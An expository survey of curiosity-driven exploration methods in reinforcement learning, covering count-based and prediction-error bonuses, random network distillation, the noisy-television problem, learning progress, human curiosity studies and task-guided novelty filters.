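# Curiosity-driven exploration in AI agents and how to decide which novelty is worth pursuing

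## How curiosity is built into a learning agent

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of methods in artificial intelligence that reward a learning agent for encountering something new or informative, in addition to any reward its task provides. Researchers developed them for tasks whose own rewards are so rare that an agent moving at random would almost never find one. The methods often work, but novelty is easy to find. A flickering screen is new every second, most new things are trivial, and some are dangerous. An agent rewarded for novelty itself will pursue all of these. Its designers therefore need a filter, which is any rule that determines which novel states, goals or actions the agent may pursue, or how strongly.

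### Why random action fails

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (in a video game, roughly the picture on the screen), takes an action (a move of the joystick), and receives a reward and the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over the long run, usually giving less weight to distant rewards. At a discount of 1% per step, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Most agents also learn a value for each state, which is an estimate of the future reward they can expect from that state. Values let an agent learn to make a move that earns nothing now but leads to reward later.

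A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards it has already received. If everything it has tried so far returned zero, it has no basis for preferring one action over another. Designers usually add some randomness, as in the ε-greedy rule, where the agent takes the best action it knows most of the time and a random one otherwise. This is enough when rewards are plentiful. But if reaching a reward takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time, random play will find it about once in a trillion attempts.

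The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard example. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) estimated that a random agent finds a key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) noted that most published agents averaged a score close to zero. By 2018, however, several groups could reliably reach about 2,500 points with no special exploration method, so only scores well above that are evidence that curiosity helps.

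### One extra term in the reward

The standard remedy changes the reward and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm alone:

total reward = extrinsic reward + η × intrinsic reward

The task gives the agent an extrinsic reward. The agent also computes an intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, for encountering something new or informative. The scale η determines how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one. Suppose a task gives 1 point after 300 steps, and the bonus can reach 1 point per step. If η is 1, the agent can collect up to 300 points by wandering among new states, so it has little reason to finish the task. If η is 0.001, the same wandering yields at most 0.3 points.

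The bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, so a policy that is optimal for the sum of task reward and bonus need not be optimal for the task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a persistent bonus can permanently keep the policy from the best solution. Designers can shrink η during training, or choose a bonus that fades by itself once the agent knows its surroundings. They often find the scale by trial. Bellemare and colleagues chose a scale of 0.05 after a coarse search. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of intrinsic returns, because the raw bonus varied greatly in size between games and over the course of training.

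### Counting visits

The oldest way to compute the bonus is to count how many times the agent has visited each state. If that count is N, the bonus is proportional to 1/√N, so a bonus of 1 on the first visit falls to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root is used because the error of an average shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate, so the bonus tracks how uncertain the agent should still be. A theoretical result cited by Bellemare and colleagues shows that a bonus of 1/N fades too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

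Counting breaks down when no state ever occurs twice. Two frames of a video game nearly always differ in some pixel, so nearly every count is zero and everything is equally new. Bellemare and colleagues got round this with a density model, a program that assigns each frame a probability on the basis of the frames so far. They read off its probability for a frame before (ρ) and after (ρ′) it has learned from that frame once more, and compute a pseudo-count:

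N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If observing a frame once more raises the density model's probability for it from 0.10 to 0.18, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only from 0.100 to 0.101, the pseudo-count is about 90, and the model has evidently been trained on many such frames. Pseudo-counts are designed so that similar frames share counts. What counts as new therefore depends on the density model's measure of similarity, and the 2016 work leaves open how to choose that measure.

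With this bonus, an agent learned to pass through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. The gain was more modest across 60 Atari games, where a standard algorithm failed to do much better than random play on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

### Predicting the next state

A second approach rewards the agent for prediction error, the gap between what its model predicted and what it observed. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, in which a forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared error of that prediction.

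Raw pixels are a poor prediction target because the agent could collect reward indefinitely from things like leaves moving in a breeze, which are nearly impossible to forecast and make no difference to it. The module therefore first trains an inverse model to predict which action came between two successive states. The features this network learns need to carry only what helps identify the action, so they can leave out the leaves. The forward model then predicts those features instead of pixels.

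Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a three-dimensional maze game with nine rooms, where the agent earned 1 point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the agents started 270 steps from the vest, the ordinary agent never learned the task, while the agent with the module solved it every time. At 350 steps, the agent with the module succeeded in 66% of runs, presumably two of three, since each algorithm was run three times. As a control, the researchers replaced the module's output with random numbers. None of those agents found the vest, so the module's success depended on the content of its signal, not just on the extra reward.

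In Super Mario Bros., the agent received no game reward and still crossed more than 30% of the first level, learning to dodge and kill enemies. It got stuck at a pit that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. It fell in and died each time, so it never received any signal that there was anything beyond the pit. A curiosity bonus replaces one distant reward with many nearby ones, but the agent still has to find each of them by chance first.

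### Imitating a random network

Burda and colleagues introduced Random Network Distillation in 2018. It uses two neural networks and needs no model of the environment. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a meaningless list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers. Its error is low on observations like those it has seen often and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as the curiosity bonus. Because the target always gives the same output for the same input, random events don't create error that training can't remove. This design was meant to address the noisy television problem, a standard thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching static because it can never predict the next frame.

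Burda and colleagues ended the task return at "game over" but continued the intrinsic return across games, reasoning that a novel state is worth finding in any game.

The agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus, 400 with a bonus for forward prediction error, and 4,753 for an average human player. One long run visited all 24 rooms. In other games, the bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,859 in Venture but made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris. The agent found no rewards in Pitfall!, where the average human scores 6,464. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, it rarely solved the level's long puzzle, which requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them immediately on easier ones. Burda and colleagues concluded that the method handles the consequences of short-term choices but not plans that span the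 whole level.

This simplicity makes the bonus harder to predict. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error is a distance between two networks' outputs, which can't be read as a number of visits, and that how fast it shrinks depends on the details of training. A designer who uses counts knows that the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, but can't calculate such a figure for the random network.

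### Novelty, surprise and information gain

These bonuses measure different things. Novelty is how unfamiliar a state is, given what the agent has already visited. Surprise is prediction error, or how unexpected a transition is given the agent's model. Information gain is how much an observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs about its environment. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) complained in *Novelty or Surprise?* that many studies use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably.

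Suppose a button in the hall of a house sends the agent to one of fifty rooms at random. On the first press, all three quantities are high. By the thousandth press, the agent has seen each room about twenty times.

- Novelty has fallen but not vanished. The count bonus for a room is about 0.22, still seven times the 0.03 for the hall.
- Surprise has not fallen at all. Each room had one chance in fifty and still has.
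- Information gain is almost nil. One more landing moves the agent's estimate for that room from about 0.020 to 0.021.

An agent that seeks surprise will keep pressing a button that gives random results forever, while one that seeks information gain will stop. Both surprise and information gain also differ from novelty. If a door that has always led to the kitchen one day opens onto the hall, the transition is very surprising even though the hall is familiar. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) makes this distinction by defining surprise as a property of transitions and novelty as a property of states. By these definitions, visit counts and the random network measure novelty, while the forward model measures surprise.

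The house is a simplified version of a real experiment. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people searched for cash prizes in a maze of 61 states, 50 of which they could enter only by a random jump. The participants who had the most to gain from searching further kept returning to the random part, and their visits showed no sign of tapering off over the rounds. A novelty-seeking model reproduced this pattern.

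The best signal depends on what the exploration is for. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in many small artificial environments. Information gain was usually best for discovering every state and for learning an accurate model, novelty was usually best for spreading visits evenly, and a mixture of the two came close to the best on all three goals. The rankings shifted a lot with the structure of the environment. These agents could compute information gain exactly, which is rarely practical with images. That difficulty partly explains why the cruder bonuses became popular.

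### The same bonuses in 2025 and 2026

The bonuses behind the earlier Atari and Mario results are still in use, and much of the recent work applies them to language models. A model training on mathematics problems typically produces a long chain of reasoning, then earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, as in Montezuma's Revenge, and models tend to settle early on a few habitual approaches.

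*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) revives the visit count, estimating it without keeping a tally. Each time the model reaches a state (the text so far), the method draws a new list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains a second network to output that list. Because the flips change on every visit, the network learns to output their average. The mean square of an average of n coin flips is 1/n, so the mean square of the network's output estimates the inverse of the visit count. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability, and adds a second bonus where several estimates of value disagree. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards variety among a group of answers to one question, and shapes the bonus so that adding it to the task reward does not change which policy is best.

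Image-based control still uses the older method of adding a curiosity bonus to the task reward. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, measure novelty and surprise separately, add both to the reward, and report faster learning on simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses no bonus. When its agent is uncertain about an unfamiliar phone app, it searches for outside information about the app.

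### Where a filter can act

A designer can influence which novelty an agent pursues by changing the bonus, the choice of goal, the schedule or the permitted actions.

Filtering the bonus means reducing or removing it for the wrong kind of novelty. The 2017 inverse model already does this for changes unrelated to the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues filter more bluntly because they found that a bonus on every word encourages aimless exploration. They keep only the highest bonuses in an answer, then only those that occur in unbroken runs, and then remove those on inherently irrelevant material, such as computer code in a mathematics task where the model cannot run it.

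The agent can also pick a destination first and explore from there, in which case the filter applies to the possible destinations. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) give a state visited N times a familiarity of N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 after one visit and 0.9 after nine, and multiply these values along the route to each destination. Their agent discards destinations whose product is too high and tends to choose the less novel ones from the rest. It therefore aims for places at the edge of what it knows that it has some chance of reaching.

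A schedule limits how much the agent explores and when, without changing which novelty counts as worthwhile. For instance, it can shrink η or cap the steps in each exploratory phase.

Restricting the agent's actions is more drastic than the other filters, which change what an action earns, or when, but leave it available. Burda and colleagues observed behaviour that might call for such a restriction. Once their agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus. The Mario agent had learned to avoid danger instead, perhaps partly because death cut off its supply of new states, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge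 the intrinsic return continued past the end of the game. A rule against jumping near skulls would stop that behaviour, but someone would have to know beforehand that skulls are deadly, and the rule would also keep the agent from reaching whatever lies behind them.

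## Pursuing only what can be learned

One response to the problem of worthless novelty is to measure novelty better. On this view, an agent that stares at static has a faulty bonus, which rewards it for observations that teach it nothing. If the bonus rewarded only learning, the agent would stop earning it from static once it had learned that it was static, and from a room once it knew the room. The remaining rewards would come from things the agent did not yet know and could learn. Nobody would have to tell the agent what matters, so the same bonus would work in a maze, a laboratory or a game that the bonus's designers had never seen.

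Results from even a crude bonus give this position some support. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward and no signal that a game had ended. Agents using inverse-model features beat random play in three quarters of the 48 Atari games, and an agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. The researchers partly credit game design, since levels are laid out so that a player who keeps finding new things also keeps scoring. In some games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

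### The noisy television

Noise caused no visible trouble in those games, so the researchers built a nine-room maze to test its effect. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal, and its only task reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Without a curiosity bonus, it did not find the goal in any run. With a bonus for prediction error, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

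Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents consistently reached the goal after long enough training. The inverse-model features did not prevent the slowdown because they keep whatever helps identify the agent's action, and a new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has just changed the channel.

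Suppose the screen shows one of 1,000 equally likely images at each press. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, or about 10 bits for each image. An agent that has learned the odds perfectly still gets about 10 bits of surprise from every press.

A bonus for learning shrinks toward zero as the agent keeps pressing, whether it rewards learning progress (the rate at which predictions improve) or information gain, while prediction error stays at about 10 bits. After 100,000 presses, the agent has seen each image about 100 times, and the small errors in its estimates of the odds add only about 0.007 bits to the unavoidable 10. Another 100,000 presses would reduce that excess to about 0.004 bits, so the learning progress over those presses is less than 0.004 bits. The information gain from one more press is about 0.007 bits after 100,000 presses and 0.0007 after a million.

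### Separating ignorance from chance

The agent is uncertain about the next image on the television and about what lies behind a door it has never opened. Its uncertainty about the door is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it. The image is unpredictable because of randomness in the world, so more data would not help, and this kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. Prediction error combines both kinds, but an agent that could tell them apart would ignore the television and open the door.

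One way to tell them apart is to train several models on the same experience and compare their predictions. Caron and colleagues give the exact form of the comparison:

expected information gain = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy is the average surprise of a prediction. If five models have all learned the television's odds, each assigns every image a probability of 1 in 1,000, and so does their average. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the five predictions are both about 10 bits, so the difference is zero. If each model is certain about what is behind the unopened door but predicts a different room, each prediction has zero entropy. Their average is spread evenly over five rooms and has an entropy of 2.3 bits, which is also the difference, so the agent can expect to learn something by opening the door.

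*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses a simpler version that works with images. It trains five networks from different starting weights on different random samples of the agent's experience, and uses the variance among their predictions as the bonus. When the images are noise, all five networks learn to predict the average image. Their predictions are still wrong, but they agree, so the bonus disappears.

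The researchers tested this with handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, while prediction error stayed higher for the random one. In a copy of the television maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error without the television and better with it. A robot arm trained on disagreement touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. The comparison with prediction error doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the arm trained on disagreement also had a more efficient training method. Disagreement depends only on the models, so the researchers could optimise it directly, without waiting to observe the result of each action.

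*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) describes an ideal end point where the models converge to identical predictions once the agent has explored the whole environment. But agreement is weaker evidence of learning than this suggests, because five networks of the same design can make the same prediction about something none of them has learned.

An alternative that takes less compute needs only one network. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) trains it to predict both the next image and how much error noise is likely to cause in that prediction. The bonus is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of the predicted noise. For example, the squared error might be 100 for both the television and a new room, while the predicted noise is 100 for the television and 10 for the room. With a multiple of 1,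 the agent gets no bonus for the television and a bonus of 90 for the room.

In small grid worlds of four and six rooms, an ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer states when it could switch on a television. The television had almost no effect on the agent that subtracted noise. The same researchers tested Random Network Distillation in Mario and Space Invaders, adding an action that replaced the game picture with a random photograph. This trapped the agent too, since a large enough set of photographs always includes another unfamiliar one.

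They also found an unplanned trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent trained on prediction error with inverse-model features went in and out perpetually, dropping dynamite as it went. This happened to earn a high score because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. With noise subtracted, the agent covered more of the maze but scored worse, so better exploration does not necessarily improve performance at the task.

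The noise estimate is itself a prediction, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that it may become less reliable the further the agent travels into new territory. A curious agent spends much of its time there. If the estimate is too high, the agent ignores something it could learn, and if it is too low, the agent can still get stuck pursuing noise.

### A bonus that fades

An agent that could compute information gain exactly would not need a separate noise estimate. Caron and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the information gain from any transition shrinks to zero as data accumulate. As this bonus fades, the agent's value estimates converge to those of the original task. Prediction error is not guaranteed to shrink to zero in a noisy environment.

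The guarantee gives little information about how soon this happens. For one standard family of models, the bonus shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the combined number of state and action dimensions, and α measures how smoothly the world responds. With three dimensions and α = 1, halving the bonus takes 32 times as much data. For a simulated ant with 27 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions, it would take more than 100 billion times as much. This is a worst-case rate for passively collected data, and a smoother world or well-chosen observations can improve on it, but the bonus could still persist through any practical training run.

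The researchers tested the idea on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added noise that was stronger at high speed and near the valley floor. Under a random policy, expected information gain fell towards zero, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off at higher values. They then used each measure as a bonus for an agent that planned 100 steps ahead with its model. The agent solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with information gain, but in only 8 with predictive entropy, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

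Much of this success came from planning. An agent that received the information-gain bonus only after acting made no progress on the task in the same number of steps, even when the noise was uniform. An agent gains little from knowing which states are worth learning about if it cannot work out how to reach them, and this kind of planning requires a lot of computation.

### Rewarding progress

Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace the oldest remedy for the noisy television to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its prediction errors fall over time. The agent then earns nothing for what it already predicts well, because there is no error left to reduce, or for static, because the error never falls. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others built on this idea in developmental robotics, which studies how a machine might acquire skills as a child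 does. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Oudeyer argues that curiosity can produce a curriculum without a teacher, as the learner moves from one activity to the next.

Rewarding learning progress also keeps an agent from getting stuck on things that are merely too hard to learn. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot playing with a bunch of keys, which jumble in a way that is not truly random but is extremely hard to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error could play with them indefinitely. An agent rewarded for progress would leave the keys alone and might return once its model had improved, since what is learnable depends on the learner as well as on the world.

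An agent can track its progress at tasks as well as in predictions. Suppose its success rate has risen from 95% to 96% on one task and from 20% to 50% on a second, and has stayed at 0% on a third. It should practise the second, where it is improving fastest. To choose this way, the agent needs only a record of its successes and failures, not a model of the world.

Progress in prediction from images long seemed hard to measure. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures it with two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is this predicted earlier error minus the actual current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The paper shows that subtracting the current error from the error of a saved older copy of the first network, though more direct, can give a negative result even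 when the agent has learned something.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, their bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. This is only a lower bound on the bonus, so a large bonus does not guarantee a large gain. The proofs also assume that noise has the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere, which is not true in a maze with a television in one corner.

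The experiments compared several remedies. In one experiment, the agent in Mountain Car had an extra control that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows the average share of the state space that each agent visited over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance in time from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
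| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress's score fell the least when noise was added, but without noise it scored about 15 points below disagreement. Its six-point lead in the noisy version is well within the variation between runs. In a three-dimensional maze, it came first in both noisy versions and finished just behind the best rival in the noise-free one. It also reached meaningful scores in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while Random Network Distillation needed 50 million. Hou and colleagues nevertheless describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

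Progress is hard to detect because it is a small difference between two noisy measurements. If an agent makes 15 attempts at an activity that is pure guesswork, with a 50% chance of success, its success rate will typically appear to rise or fall by about 26 percentage points between the first seven attempts and the last eight. Longer records reduce this error, but the agent then takes longer to notice real progress.

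Researchers also disagree about what to do when performance gets worse. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for counting the size of a change regardless of its direction. This is reasonable, because a sudden drop may mean that the world has changed and there is something new to learn. But it makes the measurement problem worse. Chance fluctuations cancel out over time if rises and falls keep their signs, but add up if the signs are removed, so a task the agent can only guess at seems to offer steady progress.

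The measure also relies on past attempts, so it can't assess an activity the agent has never tried, and it makes one with a long initial period of no progress seem impossible to learn. At the pit in Super Mario Bros. that takes 15 to 20 correct key presses, the agent would fail hundreds of times, just as it would at an impossible jump. People may get round this by judging in advance whether they are likely to learn something. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes work by Liquin and Lombrozo which found that such judgments partly trigger curiosity. An artificial agent would need some way to make these judgments.

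### Counting only what takes effort to reach

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that judges novelty without predicting the future. The agent stores observations in a memory and counts a new one as novel only if it would take more than a few steps to reach from those already stored. Changing the channel takes one step, so the new picture doesn't count as novel, however surprising it is.

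A network trained on pairs of observations from the agent's travels estimates these distances. It learns to output a value near 1 for pairs a few steps apart and near 0 for pairs much further apart. At each step, the agent compares its current observation with up to 200 others stored in memory. If nearly all of them seem far away, it receives a bonus and stores the new observation. The memory is cleared at the start of each episode.

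The researchers compared this agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in randomly generated mazes. These mazes had no television, but the standard controls included a weapon, and the module's agent learned to fire it until the ammunition ran out, because each shot changed the picture unpredictably. With no task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of area covered, versus 191 for an agent acting at random and 475 for the reachability agent. Removing the weapon helped little. The module's agent then seemed to linger by walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view a lot.

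Another test filled a quarter of the agent's view with random images. In the hardest version, where the agent could switch at will to a random one of 30 pictures, the best reachability agent's score on a goal-finding task fell from 41.6 to 18.5, still above the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's 6.9. An agent with no curiosity bonus also fell, from 27.0 to 8.5, so the images evidently made the task itself harder to learn. The reachability agent's drop is therefore not good evidence that its curiosity bonus drew it to the noise.

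Reachability judges novelty by how far the agent has to go instead of by what it can learn, and the two measures can disagree. If the television needed ten turns of a crank for each new picture, every picture could be ten steps from the last and might count as new. The results of Hou and colleagues also suggest this problem. On the handwritten digits, a later method that also measures novelty by distance in time kept assigning a higher bonus to the random transitions.

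### What people do

Psychologists have tested whether human curiosity follows learning progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* by Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), 382 people played an online game in which they guessed what cartoon monsters liked to eat. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth family's preferences were random. After 15 practice guesses on each family, players made 250 more, choosing a family each time. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible for a test, and the rest to play as they liked.

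The researchers then fitted models to each person's choices. For more than 70% of players, a model that combined recent success rate with learning progress fit better than models that used only one of them. Among players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low success rates. This is a correlation, but it fits the theory that following progress keeps learners away from tasks they can't learn.

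But as a group, the players were poor at avoiding the hopeless task. Those who expected a test made 36.9% of their guesses on the random family, compared with 25% for an even split. The players without a test made 23.4% of theirs on it. In the fitted models, the average weight on learning progress was only slightly above zero, and it varied widely between people. So learning progress helps explain people's choices but doesn't dominate them.

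Later experiments also suggest that both learning progress and novelty guide exploration. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there, and that their next choice depended on how much progress they expected and how new the alternative looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), 102 children played a touchscreen game of finding hidden characters. They also favoured activities that were newer and offered more progress, and the children who cared more about progress tended to learn better.

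Other human studies suggest that people do not rely on learnability alone to decide what to explore. The maze players studied by Modirshanechi and colleagues kept returning to the random part, as novelty-seekers would. Gruaz and colleagues list experiments that support novelty, surprise, information gain, progress, or having many options, and suggest that the best strategy may differ between experiments.

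### Learnable trivia

Imagine a room with a million drawers, each containing a slip of paper with its own ten-digit number. The numbers were chosen at random but are now fixed, so the agent's uncertainty about them is epistemic. Opening a drawer and memorising its number yields about 33 bits of information. Next door is a lever with an even chance of opening the only exit. Pulling it yields 1 bit, so an agent that maximises information gain will start with the drawers.

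The other measures do no better. Models can disagree about a drawer's contents before they are trained on it and agree afterward. The agent's success at recalling the number rises from zero to 100%, which counts as a lot of progress. The reachability rule also counts each drawer as new if the drawers are far enough apart. A network that mistook the digits for noise might skip them, but only because it misjudged what it could learn.

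The proof that information gain fades still holds here, but the gain may fade only after a million drawers, and it would never fade in a world that kept supplying new ones. A bonus for compression progress, which rewards finding shorter descriptions of past experience, would give no reward for patternless digits. It could still keep an agent busy with a million wind-up toys, each with a different mechanism to work out.

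## Pursuing only novelty that serves the goal

Only an agent that wants information for its own sake would get stuck opening the drawers. If an agent wants to get out of the room, learning a million ten-digit numbers wouldn't change what it does next, but the lever might open the exit. The agent can rate anything new by how much better it could expect to do, by its current standards, if it learned more about it. Most things that are new and learnable have no value by this measure.

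Decision analysts call this quantity the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it as the benefit of resolving an uncertainty before having to choose. Dearden, Friedman and Russell applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Bayesian Q-learning*, where it measures how much the agent can expect an exploratory action to improve its later decisions. An agent that could calculate this would need no separate drive towards novelty, since exploring would be a way of earning task reward.

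### What a trial is worth

Suppose a known option gives a reward of 0.6 each turn. An untried option also gives a fixed reward each turn, but that reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, so an agent with one turn left should choose the known option. An agent with more turns can try the new option once and then keep the better of the two. The new option has a 60% chance of being worse, and the agent then goes back to 0.6. It has a 40% chance of being better, and its reward then averages 0.8. The expected reward for each later turn is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

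| Turns left | Stay with the known option | Try the new one once, keep the better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.62 |

The trial gives up 0.1 in reward on average and gains 0.08 for every turn that follows, so it is worth making with three turns left but not with two. A bonus for information gain would be the same in both cases because the agent learns the same thing. The bonus would also stay the same if the known option's reward were 0.9, but the trial would then give up 0.4 and gain only 0.005 a turn, so the agent would need more than 81 turns to come out ahead.

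The calculation is easy here because the agent knows the range of possible payoffs, the number of turns and what it will do with the answer. In a larger environment, it would have to consider every sequence of discoveries and every decision that might depend on them. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model Based Bayesian Exploration*, avoided this by having their agent estimate the value of information only one step ahead. The agent bases this estimate on a range of plausible values for each action, which it derives from a probability distribution over how its environment might work.

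An agent that looks just one step ahead undervalues discoveries that are useful only in combination. If two drawers each hold half the combination to a safe, finding one half doesn't change what the agent would do, so its one-step value is zero, and the agent may never look for the other. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* improves on one-step lookahead by simulating further into the future. But an agent that learns from images rarely has a usable distribution over possible worlds to simulate from. Researchers working with such agents have mostly kept the cruder novelty bonus and used the task to constrain it.

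### Letting the task set the weight

Curiosity bonuses help in games like Montezuma's Revenge and do harm in games like James Bond, where the task reward is easy to find and novelty is a distraction. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried to get the help without the harm by adding a constraint:

maximise (extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward), subject to: extrinsic reward earned = the most that any policy could earn

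The agent may pursue as much novelty as it likes, provided it gives up no task reward to do so.

Nobody knows the most that any policy could earn, so the algorithm trains two policies. One pursues the task reward alone, and its score stands in for the unknown maximum. The other maximises (1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward, where α adjusts during training:

new α = α − β × (task score of the mixed policy − task score of the task-only policy)

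With a step size β of 0.01, if the mixed policy earns 80 points and the task-only policy earns 100, α rises by 0.2 and the task reward counts for more. If the mixed policy earns 120, α falls by 0.2 and the bonus counts for relatively more. When neither policy has found any reward, the difference in their scores is zero, so α does not rise. In practice, the algorithm estimates this difference from one policy's experience, which works only if the two policies behave similarly. It trains them in turn, switching when the current one stops improving.

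Chen and colleagues first tested this in a small grid world. One spot at the top gave 1 point for every step the agent spent there, and a corridor at the bottom held red dots that moved to random places at the start of each episode, so they were always new. An agent with a fixed Random Network Distillation bonus did worse than an agent with no bonus, because the dots distracted it. The agent with the adaptive weight did better than both. Its weight, α, fell for roughly the first half million steps, before the agent had found the rewarding spot, and rose after about a million.

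They then tested the agents on 61 Atari games. An agent with the ordinary bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring one trained on task reward alone, so the bonus didn't help overall. An agent with the adaptive weight had a 65% chance of outscoring the task-reward agent, and a 59% chance of outscoring a version that shrank the bonus on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, as such a schedule assumes, but in Carnival it fell towards the end and the score jumped.

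The evidence is weaker for the games where curiosity matters most, those where the ordinary bonus already beat task-only training. On these games, the adaptive version averaged a normalised score of 436, compared with 385 for the ordinary bonus, but both confidence intervals run from about 100 to more than 750. The method's clearest benefit is that it prevents curiosity from hurting performance. Its results were also less consistent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in place of Random Network Distillation, possibly because its settings depend on the choice of bonus.

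And α treats all novelty alike. It can turn down the red dots only by turning down everything else that is new.

### Looking for the microwave handle

To favour some novelty over the rest, the agent needs some information about the task. In *Concept-Driven Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) take it from a written task description. Given "Open the microwave door", a language model lists the objects to interact with, here the door handle. A vision model then marks the handle's pixels in the robot's camera images. The robot's own network learns to reproduce the marked region, and its error is used as the bonus. The error should be high in unfamiliar situations where the handle is in view, so the bonus steers the robot towards them.

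The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks with a camera on the robot's wrist. The robot succeeded in 88% of attempts on average with the bonus and 44% without it. The bonus helped least on the cabinet task, which needs little handling of the object. The robot did slightly better on that task without it. Adding a general novelty bonus to other agents often lowered their success. A policy trained in simulation to lift an object also worked on a real arm in 8 of 10 attempts, with no further training.

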